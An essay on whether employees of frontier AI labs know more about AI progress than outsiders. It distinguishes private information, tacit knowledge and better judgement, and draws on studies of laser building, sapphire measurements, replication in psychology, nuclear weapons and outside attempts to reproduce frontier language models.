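# Do employees of frontier AI labs know more about AI progress than outsiders can?

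## What an insider might know that an outsider cannot

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They test and use new models internally before selling access to them, and they hold some back altogether. A lab's current employees, or insiders, can therefore work with systems that nobody outside the lab has seen. Outsiders, including academics, forecasters and most regulators, have no access to a lab's unpublished work, so they rely on what the labs publish and sell, and on leaks. Insiders often say that outsiders therefore can't see how fast AI is progressing.

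The best-known version of the claim that insiders know more comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that only a few hundred people could see what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, and he counted himself among them.

Current employees tend to describe what has changed in their own work. By late July 2026, more than a thousand staff of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement in favour of building the means to slow AI development deliberately. Seventy had left comments by the time a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that models do more of the work every month and that this has significantly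 sped up the company's progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, reported writing code by hand a year earlier but no longer doing so. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic decisions about AI are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to make them.

In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a more alarming claim. More than two dozen sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked the researchers themselves.

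Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview from early 2026. He said the lack of public recognition of how far AI had come had surprised him more than anything else in the previous three years. But he was complaining about people "within the bubble and outside the bubble", so the divide he had in mind was not simply between lab employees and outsiders.

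A lot of money and policy depends on whether to believe lab employees. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) reports that software companies lost $2 trillion in market value in early 2026 as investors worked out, week by week, which human tasks the newest models could take on. A few weeks' warning would have been worth a lot to those investors, and Aschenbrenner himself went on to run a hedge fund. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) points out that companies in the United States largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour in their models. Officials therefore depend on the people they are supposed to oversee. A journalist who hears about a frightening model from an unnamed employee usually cannot try it. Investors, officials and journalists are all tempted by deference, which means adopting someone's view because of their position, without checking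 their reasons.

### Three claims in one

"You would understand if you worked here" can mean at least three things, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Insiders may know more because they hold private information, meaning facts that someone could write down and share but keeps secret. The standard example is the test results of an unreleased model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's own safety framework, and it moved the model into more secure research environments. OpenAI's public account of this, in *Research acceleration* (2026), is dated September 6. An employee could have told an outsider about the evidence in one sentence, and the outsider would then have known it just as well.

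Insiders may also have tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, and which they usually pass on by working or talking together. For example, several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Few people would have come if the documentation had been enough.

Knowing more can also mean being a better judge of how fast AI is moving and where it is going. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called it a very weak criterion, said that people had misread it as a forecast about engineers' jobs, and admitted that he might not have predicted the particular direction that code took. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with ten years in AI, wrote in her *Pacing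 the Frontier* comment that progress surprises her "again and again", however often she updates her predictions. It is not obvious that someone whom AI progress keeps surprising forecasts it better than an outsider who extrapolates public trends, though she may do better than an outsider who has never looked at them.

A person can have know-how without knowing a lab's current secrets, as someone who left two years ago might. A sales employee may hear the secrets but lack the know-how. Even someone with both can forecast badly.

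The remedy depends on what kind of advantage insiders have. If it is private information, a government can remove the advantage by requiring disclosure. If it is tacit knowledge, disclosure will achieve less, and a regulator would do better to hire people from the labs or place its own staff inside them. Deferring to insiders' forecasts would be justified only if they had better judgement, and only on the kinds of question where they had shown it.

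### Knowing more than one can tell

Of the three, only tacit knowledge needs explaining. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, and he summarised it as "we can know more than we can tell". In his example, people can recognise a face they know among a thousand others, but usually cannot say how.

Charles Lowney, a philosopher writing in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), raises the worry that the phrase "tacit knowledge" contradicts itself. Something nobody can state hardly seems to be knowledge, and once somebody states it, it is no longer tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins rejects this worry in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply in the same issue. He argues that a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it. He also sees no puzzle in the same knowledge being tacit on one day and explicit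 on another.

Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds by what stops people from saying it. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed Collins's book, gives medical examples.

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is unsaid but sayable. A doctor who is running late fails to notice that his patient is annoyed, and the patient does not mention it. Often the knower simply doesn't realise what the other person needs to be told, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences".
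- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the human body and its limits. A patient cannot report how a rash follows the level of antibodies in her blood, because people cannot sense antibodies. A machine could measure them, so this knowledge too can be spelled out in principle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living in it. A patient judges that her new doctor is kinder than the old one. That takes a sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor, and no formula gives it.

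Collins thinks that only collective tacit knowledge resists being spelled out, at least "as far as we can foresee". He also counts deliberate secrets as relational tacit knowledge, since nothing about a secret itself prevents people from stating it. For AI labs, it is better to treat secrets separately, as private information. A law could make employees disclose what they knowingly withhold under a confidentiality agreement, but it could not make them write down something they haven't thought to mention.

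Tim Thornton objects, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, that Collins confuses knowledge with the things it is about. He traces this to Collins's test for what is explicit, which is based on any physical pattern that can carry information (a "string"), whereas Thornton would look for words or signs. Lowney thinks Collins draws too sharp a line between a craftsman's skill and social fluency. Collins answers that real activities nearly always mix all three kinds. That seems right, so we shouldn't expect a whole job, such as training a model, to fit into just one.

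Collins remarks that all kinds of tacit knowledge look and feel the same to the people involved, because acquiring any of them takes contact with someone who has it. So an insider may sincerely believe that an outsider could never learn something from reading, and still be wrong, because the missing knowledge might fit in a page of notes that nobody has written.

### Which kinds an AI lab could hold

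AI research happens mostly in code and conversation, so it relies less on somatic knowledge than surgery or glass-blowing does, but it probably still involves some. A researcher who sees at a glance that a training run is going wrong may be using a skill similar to recognising a face.

Relational tacit knowledge must be plentiful. Any large project produces code and settings that work for reasons nobody recorded, and failed experiments that nobody wrote up. But much of this knowledge could have been put into words all along, as OpenAI's experience suggests. Attendance at its office hours fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions entirely, because researchers were taking their problems to coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own). The agents couldn't pick up answers by chatting with colleagues, so they presumably worked them out from code, logs and trial and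 error. An outsider with the same files and the same agent might be able to do so too. OpenAI says this evidence is anecdotal, though posts to one of its main technical-support channels also fell.

Collective tacit knowledge is the best candidate for something outsiders cannot learn by reading. It would include a sense of which results to trust and which ideas deserve a large share of the company's computing power. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that when experiments conflict in novel research, scientists can only decide between them by judging who is competent, and that this judgement rests on collective tacit knowledge. OpenAI says that its people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. This knowledge may belong to one company, in which case even a rival lab's staff lack it, or to AI researchers in general, in which case a well-connected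 academic may already have most of it.

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans also distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk and judge as practitioners do without being able to do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that interactional expertise can be as good as a practitioner's own understanding for making technical judgements, and they have tested this experimentally. It is slow to acquire. Collins spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists before he could pass for one in a restricted written test. He and Evans suspect that it also decays without continued contact with the field.

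If Collins and Evans are right, an outsider could judge a claim about a frontier model without being able to train one, but only after long and regular conversation with people who can. They also warn that a clear explanation of a science makes readers feel they understand it when they do not, and a lab's clearly written blog post may have the same effect.

### What "AI progress" covers

People who disagree about AI progress are often talking about different things. Three of these should be considered separately, because insiders are much better placed to know about some than others.

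Insiders have the clearest advantage in knowing about present capability, which is what AI systems can do now, including systems that nobody outside can use. But outsiders learn some of this too, because results get out even when the models are not released. Mills gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years until a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof with the help of an unreleased Claude model. Everyone who read the news then knew something important about a model they could not use.

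Insiders see far more evidence of the speed of research, meaning how quickly the labs' work turns into better models. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total had been below the humans'. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. But the company warns that computing power had grown too, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures because other bottlenecks remain. An employee who feels the acceleration every day still has to estimate how much faster the models are improving, and could be far off.

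Working at a lab helps least with predicting AI's effects on society, such as those on jobs, politics and war. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Amodei wrote that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years, and he warned of massive job losses. His daily work informs the claim about capability, but job losses also depend on how employers and voters respond. He told Patel that large companies adopt even easy tools months later than start-ups do, because of legal and security checks. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins says that scientists who move outside their own experience become like laypeople. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions, fits this pattern. It rates him as more convincing on computing and energy than on political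 coalitions, though he is only one forecaster and a former employee.

### What would settle each claim

Dated records could test whether private information gives employees an advantage. They would show when employees learned of a capability or a method, and when a well-informed outsider could have known it. The gap, measured in months, is the lead time. A long lead time on facts that would have changed an outsider's mind would confirm the advantage. Short lead times would count against it, and so would secrets that outsiders had already roughly guessed before they were published. Employees of one lab are outsiders to the others, so a secret held by a single company gives most of the industry's employees no advantage.

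Tacit knowledge is harder to isolate. The ideal test would be to give capable outsiders every document, all the code and enough computing power, and see whether they could match the lab's results. If they failed until someone from the lab came to help, as in Collins's early study of scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, that would be strong evidence that the work depends on tacit knowledge. If they succeeded from the written record alone, that would refute the claim, at least for that piece of work. In practice, a team that falls short of a frontier model may have lacked money, chips, data or a secret that could be written down in a few lines, none of which is tacit knowledge.

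Testing whether insiders have better judgement requires forecasts made in advance, on questions precise enough to score, with insiders and outsiders answering the same questions at the same time. Amodei's forecast about "90% of the code" was too vague, because it could mean the code at Anthropic or the code in the world, and he would get a different score for each. If insiders clearly beat informed outsiders, that would support the claim that they have better judgement. Secret facts might still explain their lead, so a fair comparison would also give some of the outsiders those facts and see whether the gap closed. If insiders did no better than outsiders who had only public data, the claim would fail, even if the insiders also had secret facts.

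## Case studies of laboratories and what written accounts leave out

Sociologists have watched researchers in other fields try to repeat difficult work from the written record, which is roughly what the ideal test of tacit knowledge would require. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed British physicists trying to build a new kind of gas laser. They had difficulties that a lack of money or equipment can't explain. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, any laser laboratory already had most of it, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

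### Building a laser from the literature

A gas laser can produce more power at higher pressure, but above a few thousandths of an atmosphere an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc, a narrow spark that leaves most of the gas unexcited. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser avoids this with pulses too short for an arc to form. It sends them across the tube instead of along it, which keeps the voltage manageable.

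A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first got the laser to work early in 1968. The work stayed classified for two years. When Origin submitted an article in late 1969, the journal rejected it because a referee did not find it particularly interesting, so Origin held a news conference instead. Most British physicists first heard of the laser from a short note in New Scientist in January 1970. A more detailed journal article followed in June.

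In the summer of 1971 Collins traced seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers. He asked each laboratory for the names of others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. Several groups had tried to build the laser from what was, by the time he wrote, a considerable literature, but nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. One British group outside the seven built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work and the group gave up.

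Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved people moving for a long period, such as on a fellowship or student placement. Personal ties mattered a great deal. One link existed because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory. The helper also had to have built a laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

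Some of what the papers left out was secret. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always shows that you have done something, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other physicists admitted, under close technical questioning, that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed. A stricter journal editor could have made the physicists publish some of this private information.

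Other omissions were accidental. A scientist from Origin looked at a laser that another laboratory had built and saw that its success depended on the inductance of its transformer. Inductance is a circuit's tendency to resist changes in current, so it affects how sharply a pulse can rise. At the time, people thought the transformer hardly mattered. The scientist said he noticed this only because of previous experience. Someone copying the laser would have had no reason to look for a similar transformer, and the laser's owners would not have thought to mention it.

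Builders had the opposite problem with the electrodes, taking too much care over something unimportant. The source laboratory for one model described the shape of its electrodes with a set of equations, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had roughed out the shapes with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

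Either point could have been stated in a sentence once somebody had noticed it. This is relational tacit knowledge, which can be put into words but hasn't been. In this case the owners of the working laser didn't know the missing information either, so asking them harder questions, or requiring them to disclose everything they knew, would not have revealed it.

### Skill without understanding

The laser study is best known for showing that know-how travels with people. Its interviews also show that the people who had the know-how did not understand their own device.

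The inventors built the first TEA laser by trial and error, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. They found the more advanced "double discharge" version while trying to improve the first. They replaced rows of pins with fins, which worked badly. Guessing that the electric field was too uniform, they added trigger wires to disturb it. The discharge improved, but for reasons unrelated to their guess. One scientist told Collins that he had four theories of how these lasers worked, all contradicting each other. It later seemed that some versions depended on a stream of electrons and others on ultraviolet light. Another physicist said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because they worked perhaps one day in five.

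Origin's lead was also shorter than two years of secrecy might suggest. In a footnote, Collins says that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind it in building a double discharge laser, although neither seems to have thought of the simpler pin version. He takes this as a sign that a laboratory could reinvent the device without reading about it.

Origin's staff knew before anyone else that the laser worked, which was valuable knowledge because experts had called it impossible. But people can build and adjust something without knowing why it works, and someone with four contradictory theories about that is poorly placed to say how much further the design can be improved. Staff at a frontier lab could easily be in this position. They might be very good at improving models and still have little idea whether the next improvement will be large or small.

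### Judging a skill before seeing it work

An outsider often has to decide whom to believe before getting their own results. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes physicists who did this and turned out to be right. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly a material stops ringing after being struck. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q because they add less noise. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs in sapphire of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, although groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland had tried.

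Western physicists had some reasons to trust the claim before they visited Moscow. It broke no physical law, and Braginsky was well known in the field, although one of his group's early experiments had led to a public disagreement with the American physicist Robert Dicke. A stronger reason was that mistakes in this experiment nearly always make the Q look too low. The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay. Energy can leak out through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, but very little can add energy by accident. But the Russians might have had unusually good crystals, and they did nothing to discourage that idea.

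In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Glasgow group came away convinced by the Moscow team. They then spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left them, and measured a Q no higher than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him. In June 1999 he returned with another crystal, and after a further week they measured a Q of over 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the high Q did not depend on the Russian sapphire. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

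Checkhov had convinced the Glasgow group with advice that worked. Their leader told Collins that when Checkhov suggested a change to the apparatus, the reading improved, and when he warned that a change would make it worse, it did. This was better than deference, because the group was checking his advice against the equipment all week. But they trusted him well beyond what they had checked. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, an excuse like the one about the wrong crystal would almost count as disproof. We can't infer from a single success how often an impressive visitor turns out to be mistaken.

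One of Checkhov's skills was using very short threads. Braginsky's book contained a diagram of one, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic drawing. Checkhov also halved the time spent pumping out the chamber, because a rough vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. The book mentioned that the thread needed a fatty film, such as pork fat, but no vocabulary exists for describing the right amount. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow physicists found by trial that only some of them had suitable skin. They said that, above all, they learned patience. They had been tempted to accept a reading that stayed the same over several runs, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

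This kind of patience depends on knowing how hard the task is, so Collins suggests that papers report how many attempts the first success took and how many a typical success takes now. This would take a few lines and reveal no technique. Readers would then know whether a month of failure was a reason to give up.

Personal contact was not the only way to achieve high Q measurements, however. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication that used tungsten wire, and an American group had measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method.

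### When nobody agrees on the right result

The laser builders and the Glasgow group knew what success would look like. Researchers who disagree about whether something exists don't have that check, and they can fall into what Collins calls the experimenter's regress. For example, a physicist might report gravitational waves much stronger than theory allows, and a second laboratory might build a detector and see nothing.

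1. To find out whether the waves exist, physicists need a detector that works.
2. To find out whether a detector works, they would normally check that it gives the right result.
3. The right result is a signal if the waves exist, and no signal if they don't.
4. Whether the waves exist is what they were trying to find out, so they are back where they started.

The second laboratory can conclude that there are no such waves, and the first can reply that the second built a bad detector. Because skill is partly tacit, neither can settle the matter by showing that it followed the instructions. Collins concluded that only social processes, including rhetoric, prestige and friendship, end these disputes.

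That conclusion is too strong as a general account of experiments. The regress arises only when the disputed result is the only test of competence. It doesn't arise with a TEA laser, which either produces a beam or doesn't. With sapphire, a high reading was strong evidence by itself because it is so hard to get one by mistake, while a low reading was weak evidence. When errors run mostly in one direction, a single good result can settle a dispute that any number of failures would leave open.

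Psychology is a useful check on these case studies because it is a different kind of science and its researchers now deliberately repeat each other's work. In *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed sixteen Dutch-funded replication projects, mostly in psychology. They interviewed all the lead researchers and about twenty others, and watched the work in six projects.

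Many of the researchers expected just to follow the original procedure, but the instructions were vague, and many teams had to consult the original authors. One assistant copied her supervisor to learn to be "strict and cold" enough to put participants under stress. Training on an eye tracker consisted largely of advice to practise and get a feeling for it. Even recent protocols written with openness in mind needed video calls to explain them. So Collins's observation about instructions holds up half a century later in another discipline.

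His account of disputes holds up less well. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found that most of the arguing took place before anyone had collected data. Teams wrote down in advance what would count as a successful replication, often with the original authors' approval. In one project, where 98% of the original participants had behaved as predicted, the team debated whether to require 75% or 50%, and chose 75% partly because reviewers might find 50% too lenient. This was still negotiation, but nobody yet knew whether the results would meet either threshold. Some arguments still came later. One team missed its own criteria in some laboratories and then debated at length whether to call the result a failure, since some members thought the criteria had been badly chosen.

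The psychology cases are weaker evidence of tacit skill than the laser. When a laser finally works, we know that its builders have acquired whatever they were missing. But after a failed replication, which was common in these projects, it is unclear whether the replicators lacked some skill or the original finding was a fluke.

### Whether a skill can die out

If some knowledge exists only in people, a society could lose it by letting them retire without successors. Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh made this argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. The full argument is in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and from the history of how other countries got the bomb.

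Los Alamos is mainly an example of experts misjudging their own task. Its physicists understood the relevant physics as well as anyone alive, but they underestimated the work involved by a factor of dozens. By early 1943 they had the basic idea of an atomic bomb and most of the nuclear physics. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had written in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff was about 3,000. The physicists had assumed, for instance, that they could get a suitable gun from the military to fire one piece of uranium into another, but then found that nobody made one that was fast and light enough.

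The interviews matter more for a comparison with AI, because by the 1980s weapons designers did much of their work on computers. A modern American design program had between 100,000 and a million lines of code. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs were approximations, and that knowing which parts to trust took experience. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and they did not know why. One designer tried to put his knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a relevant physics background needed about five years to become useful, and by one estimate the United States had about fifty good designers.

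The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five years to build a bomb. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan then took several years to master. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted but lacked skilled people, and had not finished a bomb by 1991.

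There are good reasons to doubt that this amounts to a skill that could vanish. The designers had an interest in stressing judgement, since many were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that none of the computing specialists they interviewed argued that explicit knowledge was enough. The time each country took to build a bomb also includes making plutonium or enriched uranium, often the largest part of the job, so it doesn't measure how long the design took. And every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked. By contrast, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests failed. This was partly because it chose an unusual design, but the failures still count against the view that closeness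 to the original team is what matters.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment", in which the US government's Livermore laboratory asked three physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi locate most of the difficulty of making a bomb in engineering and manufacture, which the three did not have to attempt, but the experiment still counts against the idea that a workable design requires an apprenticeship.

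The two sociologists make several of these objections themselves. They add that later builders know that a bomb is possible, that the civilian nuclear industry teaches some of the same skills, and that a crude weapon might need much less skill than a sophisticated one. In the book they compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a country down without stopping it. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi are bolder and call the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". The cautious version seems better supported, because the histories show that copying is slow, but not that a country which once had the skill would lose it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) also gives the idea a more modest role, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes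 to its materials and institutions.

### How far this carries over to software

Unlike a laser, which has to be rebuilt by hand, a program can be run by anyone who has a copy. An outsider who obtained a frontier lab's code and trained model would have a working system without learning any of the lab's skills. So much of what labs have and outsiders lack is probably private information, even where a laser laboratory would have needed tacit knowledge.

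But outsiders seldom get the code. They get a paper or a blog post, which puts them in much the same position as British physicists in 1970. One of the psychology projects shows that the problem also arises in work done on a computer. A researcher whom Brenninkmeijer and colleagues call Celine was repeating an analysis of scanner data from a paper that she thought was well reported. She said her team could not have replicated the analysis at all without talking to the original authors. Nobody had written down the missing details, but the authors could supply them once she asked, and the original analysis script might have done so too.

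The bomb designers' experience suggests that code doesn't contain the judgement of the people who use it, but the comparison probably overstates how hard that judgement is to replace in AI. Weapons designers could not put instruments inside an exploding bomb where they most wanted them, and each test was very expensive. AI researchers can stop a training run, inspect it and repeat a small version many times. Someone without the tacit knowledge may therefore be able to replace it with trial and error, which is how the inventors of the TEA laser got theirs to work. Coding agents should make this easier, since they can spend days making small changes to a setting, which would take a person Checkhov's patience. The largest training runs are the exception, because few organisations can afford to get one wrong. That is one reason outsiders' attempts to reproduce AI models are more direct evidence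 than any analogy with lasers.

These studies also can't show how common the problem is. Collins admits that he chose an untypical field, which probably suited his argument unusually well because it was new and experimental. Sociologists have little reason to visit a laboratory that quickly reproduced a result by following a paper. In the sapphire case, Collins found no sign that the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, which people absorb as they absorb a native language, had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the same scientific culture. Academic AI researchers and lab employees have usually had similar training, so the gap between them may also consist mostly of things that one could tell or show the other.

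The experimenter's regress probably does carry over to arguments about what a model can do. If an outside tester reports that a model fails at some task, the lab can answer that the tester prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. The obvious sign of good prompting is that the model succeeds, but whether it can succeed is the point in dispute. As with sapphire, though, the errors mostly run in one direction. Poor testing can easily make a capable model look weak, but a model is very unlikely to produce a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem by accident. A lab that wants outsiders to believe in a capability can therefore often show them a result they can check for themselves.

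## Outsiders who tried to match frontier models

If frontier labs had a lot of know-how that was hard to pass on, outside teams with similar computing power should fail to match the labs' models, or take years to do so. Several teams have tried, and most released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so we can see how well they did.

These teams are experts, though. Engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek are outsiders to OpenAI, but they train large models for a living. If they can match OpenAI, that doesn't mean a regulator could.

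### The copies of GPT-3

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a long paper in 2020 but did not release the model. In 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, which it built to match GPT-3's size, and an international research collaboration released BLOOM, which was slightly larger.

Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, counted both OPT and BLOOM as failures. He looked for the reasons by comparing the published papers on these models with those on GPT-3 and PaLM, a large Google model. In his slides, *GPT-3/ChatGPT*, he puts the quality of the training text first. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM had used a classifier to filter out low-quality text, and the OPT and BLOOM teams had not. He also lists the removal of duplicates, the variety of the text, and changes that developers made partway through training.

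Comparing papers can't show which of these differences mattered. But Yang found them by reading, so they could be put into words. The people copying GPT-3 may have read about the classifier without realising how important it was, much as builders of the TEA laser overlooked the electrical transformer.

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* also announced the release of the team's "full logbook detailing the day-to-day training process", which labs rarely publish. The logbook goes much further than Collins's request that physicists report how many attempts a success had taken. Over two months, on 992 chips, the team restarted training by hand 35 times and replaced more than a hundred machines. *OPT-175B*, a set of technical notes that draws on the logbook, calculates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

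A lot of the skill, then, lay in keeping a training run going despite failures. That skill was soon written into software. When Meta trained a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, about two years later, the run had 419 failures in 54 days, and software handled 99% of the recoveries.

### How much depends on the company

A few case histories can't tell us how much it matters in general which company trains a model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and a figure for the computing power that went into training it. They fitted this equation:

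log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

The log-odds is the score on a scale that stretches near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder. The compute term is the expected score of a model trained with that much compute. The period effect measures progress that all developers shared. The company effect is how far a company's models beat others with the same compute from the same period, and the model effect is whatever remains.

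Mertens and colleagues found that company effects explained 14–18% of the differences in scores. That share reached 34% in some comparisons of only the large or only the small models from major developers. In the full sample, compute explained 32%, and the largest part, 47%, was specific to the individual model.

A company effect can also be expressed as a multiple of compute. Ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so a company with an effect of 1.4 gets the same score as a typical small developer that uses about 60 times as much compute (10^(1.4/0.79)). Microsoft and Nvidia are near the top of the range, where the largest multiple is 61. DeepSeek's multiple is only 2.3.

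I doubt that the 61-fold advantage reflects an enormous amount of know-how, because the models behind it relied partly on compute that the equation doesn't include. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text that bigger models had written. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model, and its compute figure appears to leave out the larger model's training.

Mertens and colleagues say a company effect could include good datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning strategies and "engineering excellence". A company can buy a dataset, and a fine-tuning strategy might fit on a page. Of these, probably only some of the engineering is tacit, so the 14–18% isn't an estimate of tacit knowledge. It isn't an upper limit either. Only a company skilled at keeping a huge training run going can use so many chips, so that skill would show up in the equation as compute.

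The results are different at the frontier. The best model in the earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%. The best in the latest period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% with nearly 5,000 times the compute. Compute accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. The extra compute was more than enough to explain the improvement. The difference between the two companies' effects contributed about a tenth as much as the extra compute, and GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models.

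The analysis doesn't rule out special knowledge at the leading labs, for two reasons. First, the dataset contains only a handful of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and their training compute comes from outside estimates. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is roughly tenfold, but the margin of error is so wide that the true advantage could be far larger or nonexistent. Second, the analysis leaves out reasoning models, the labs' biggest secret of the period, because data on the compute they use while answering was lacking.

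### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. It learns to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI did not publish the method, and it hid o1's raw reasoning from users.

Outsiders did have clues. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher associated with the idea. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer.

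DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that this was 130 days after a proprietary model first scored as high. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 scored 12 points below the first reasoning model on a different set of benchmarks. DeepSeek closed that gap with a revised version in May, eight and a half months after the first reasoning model's release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

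Other labs followed within months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, a well-equipped rival needed to know little more than that it was possible.

An older case from biology is better documented. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its system AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but it gave only a broad outline of the design. A small academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold, seven months later, on the same day that DeepMind published the details. Working from the outline, the team reached about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

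### How far behind outsiders are now

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

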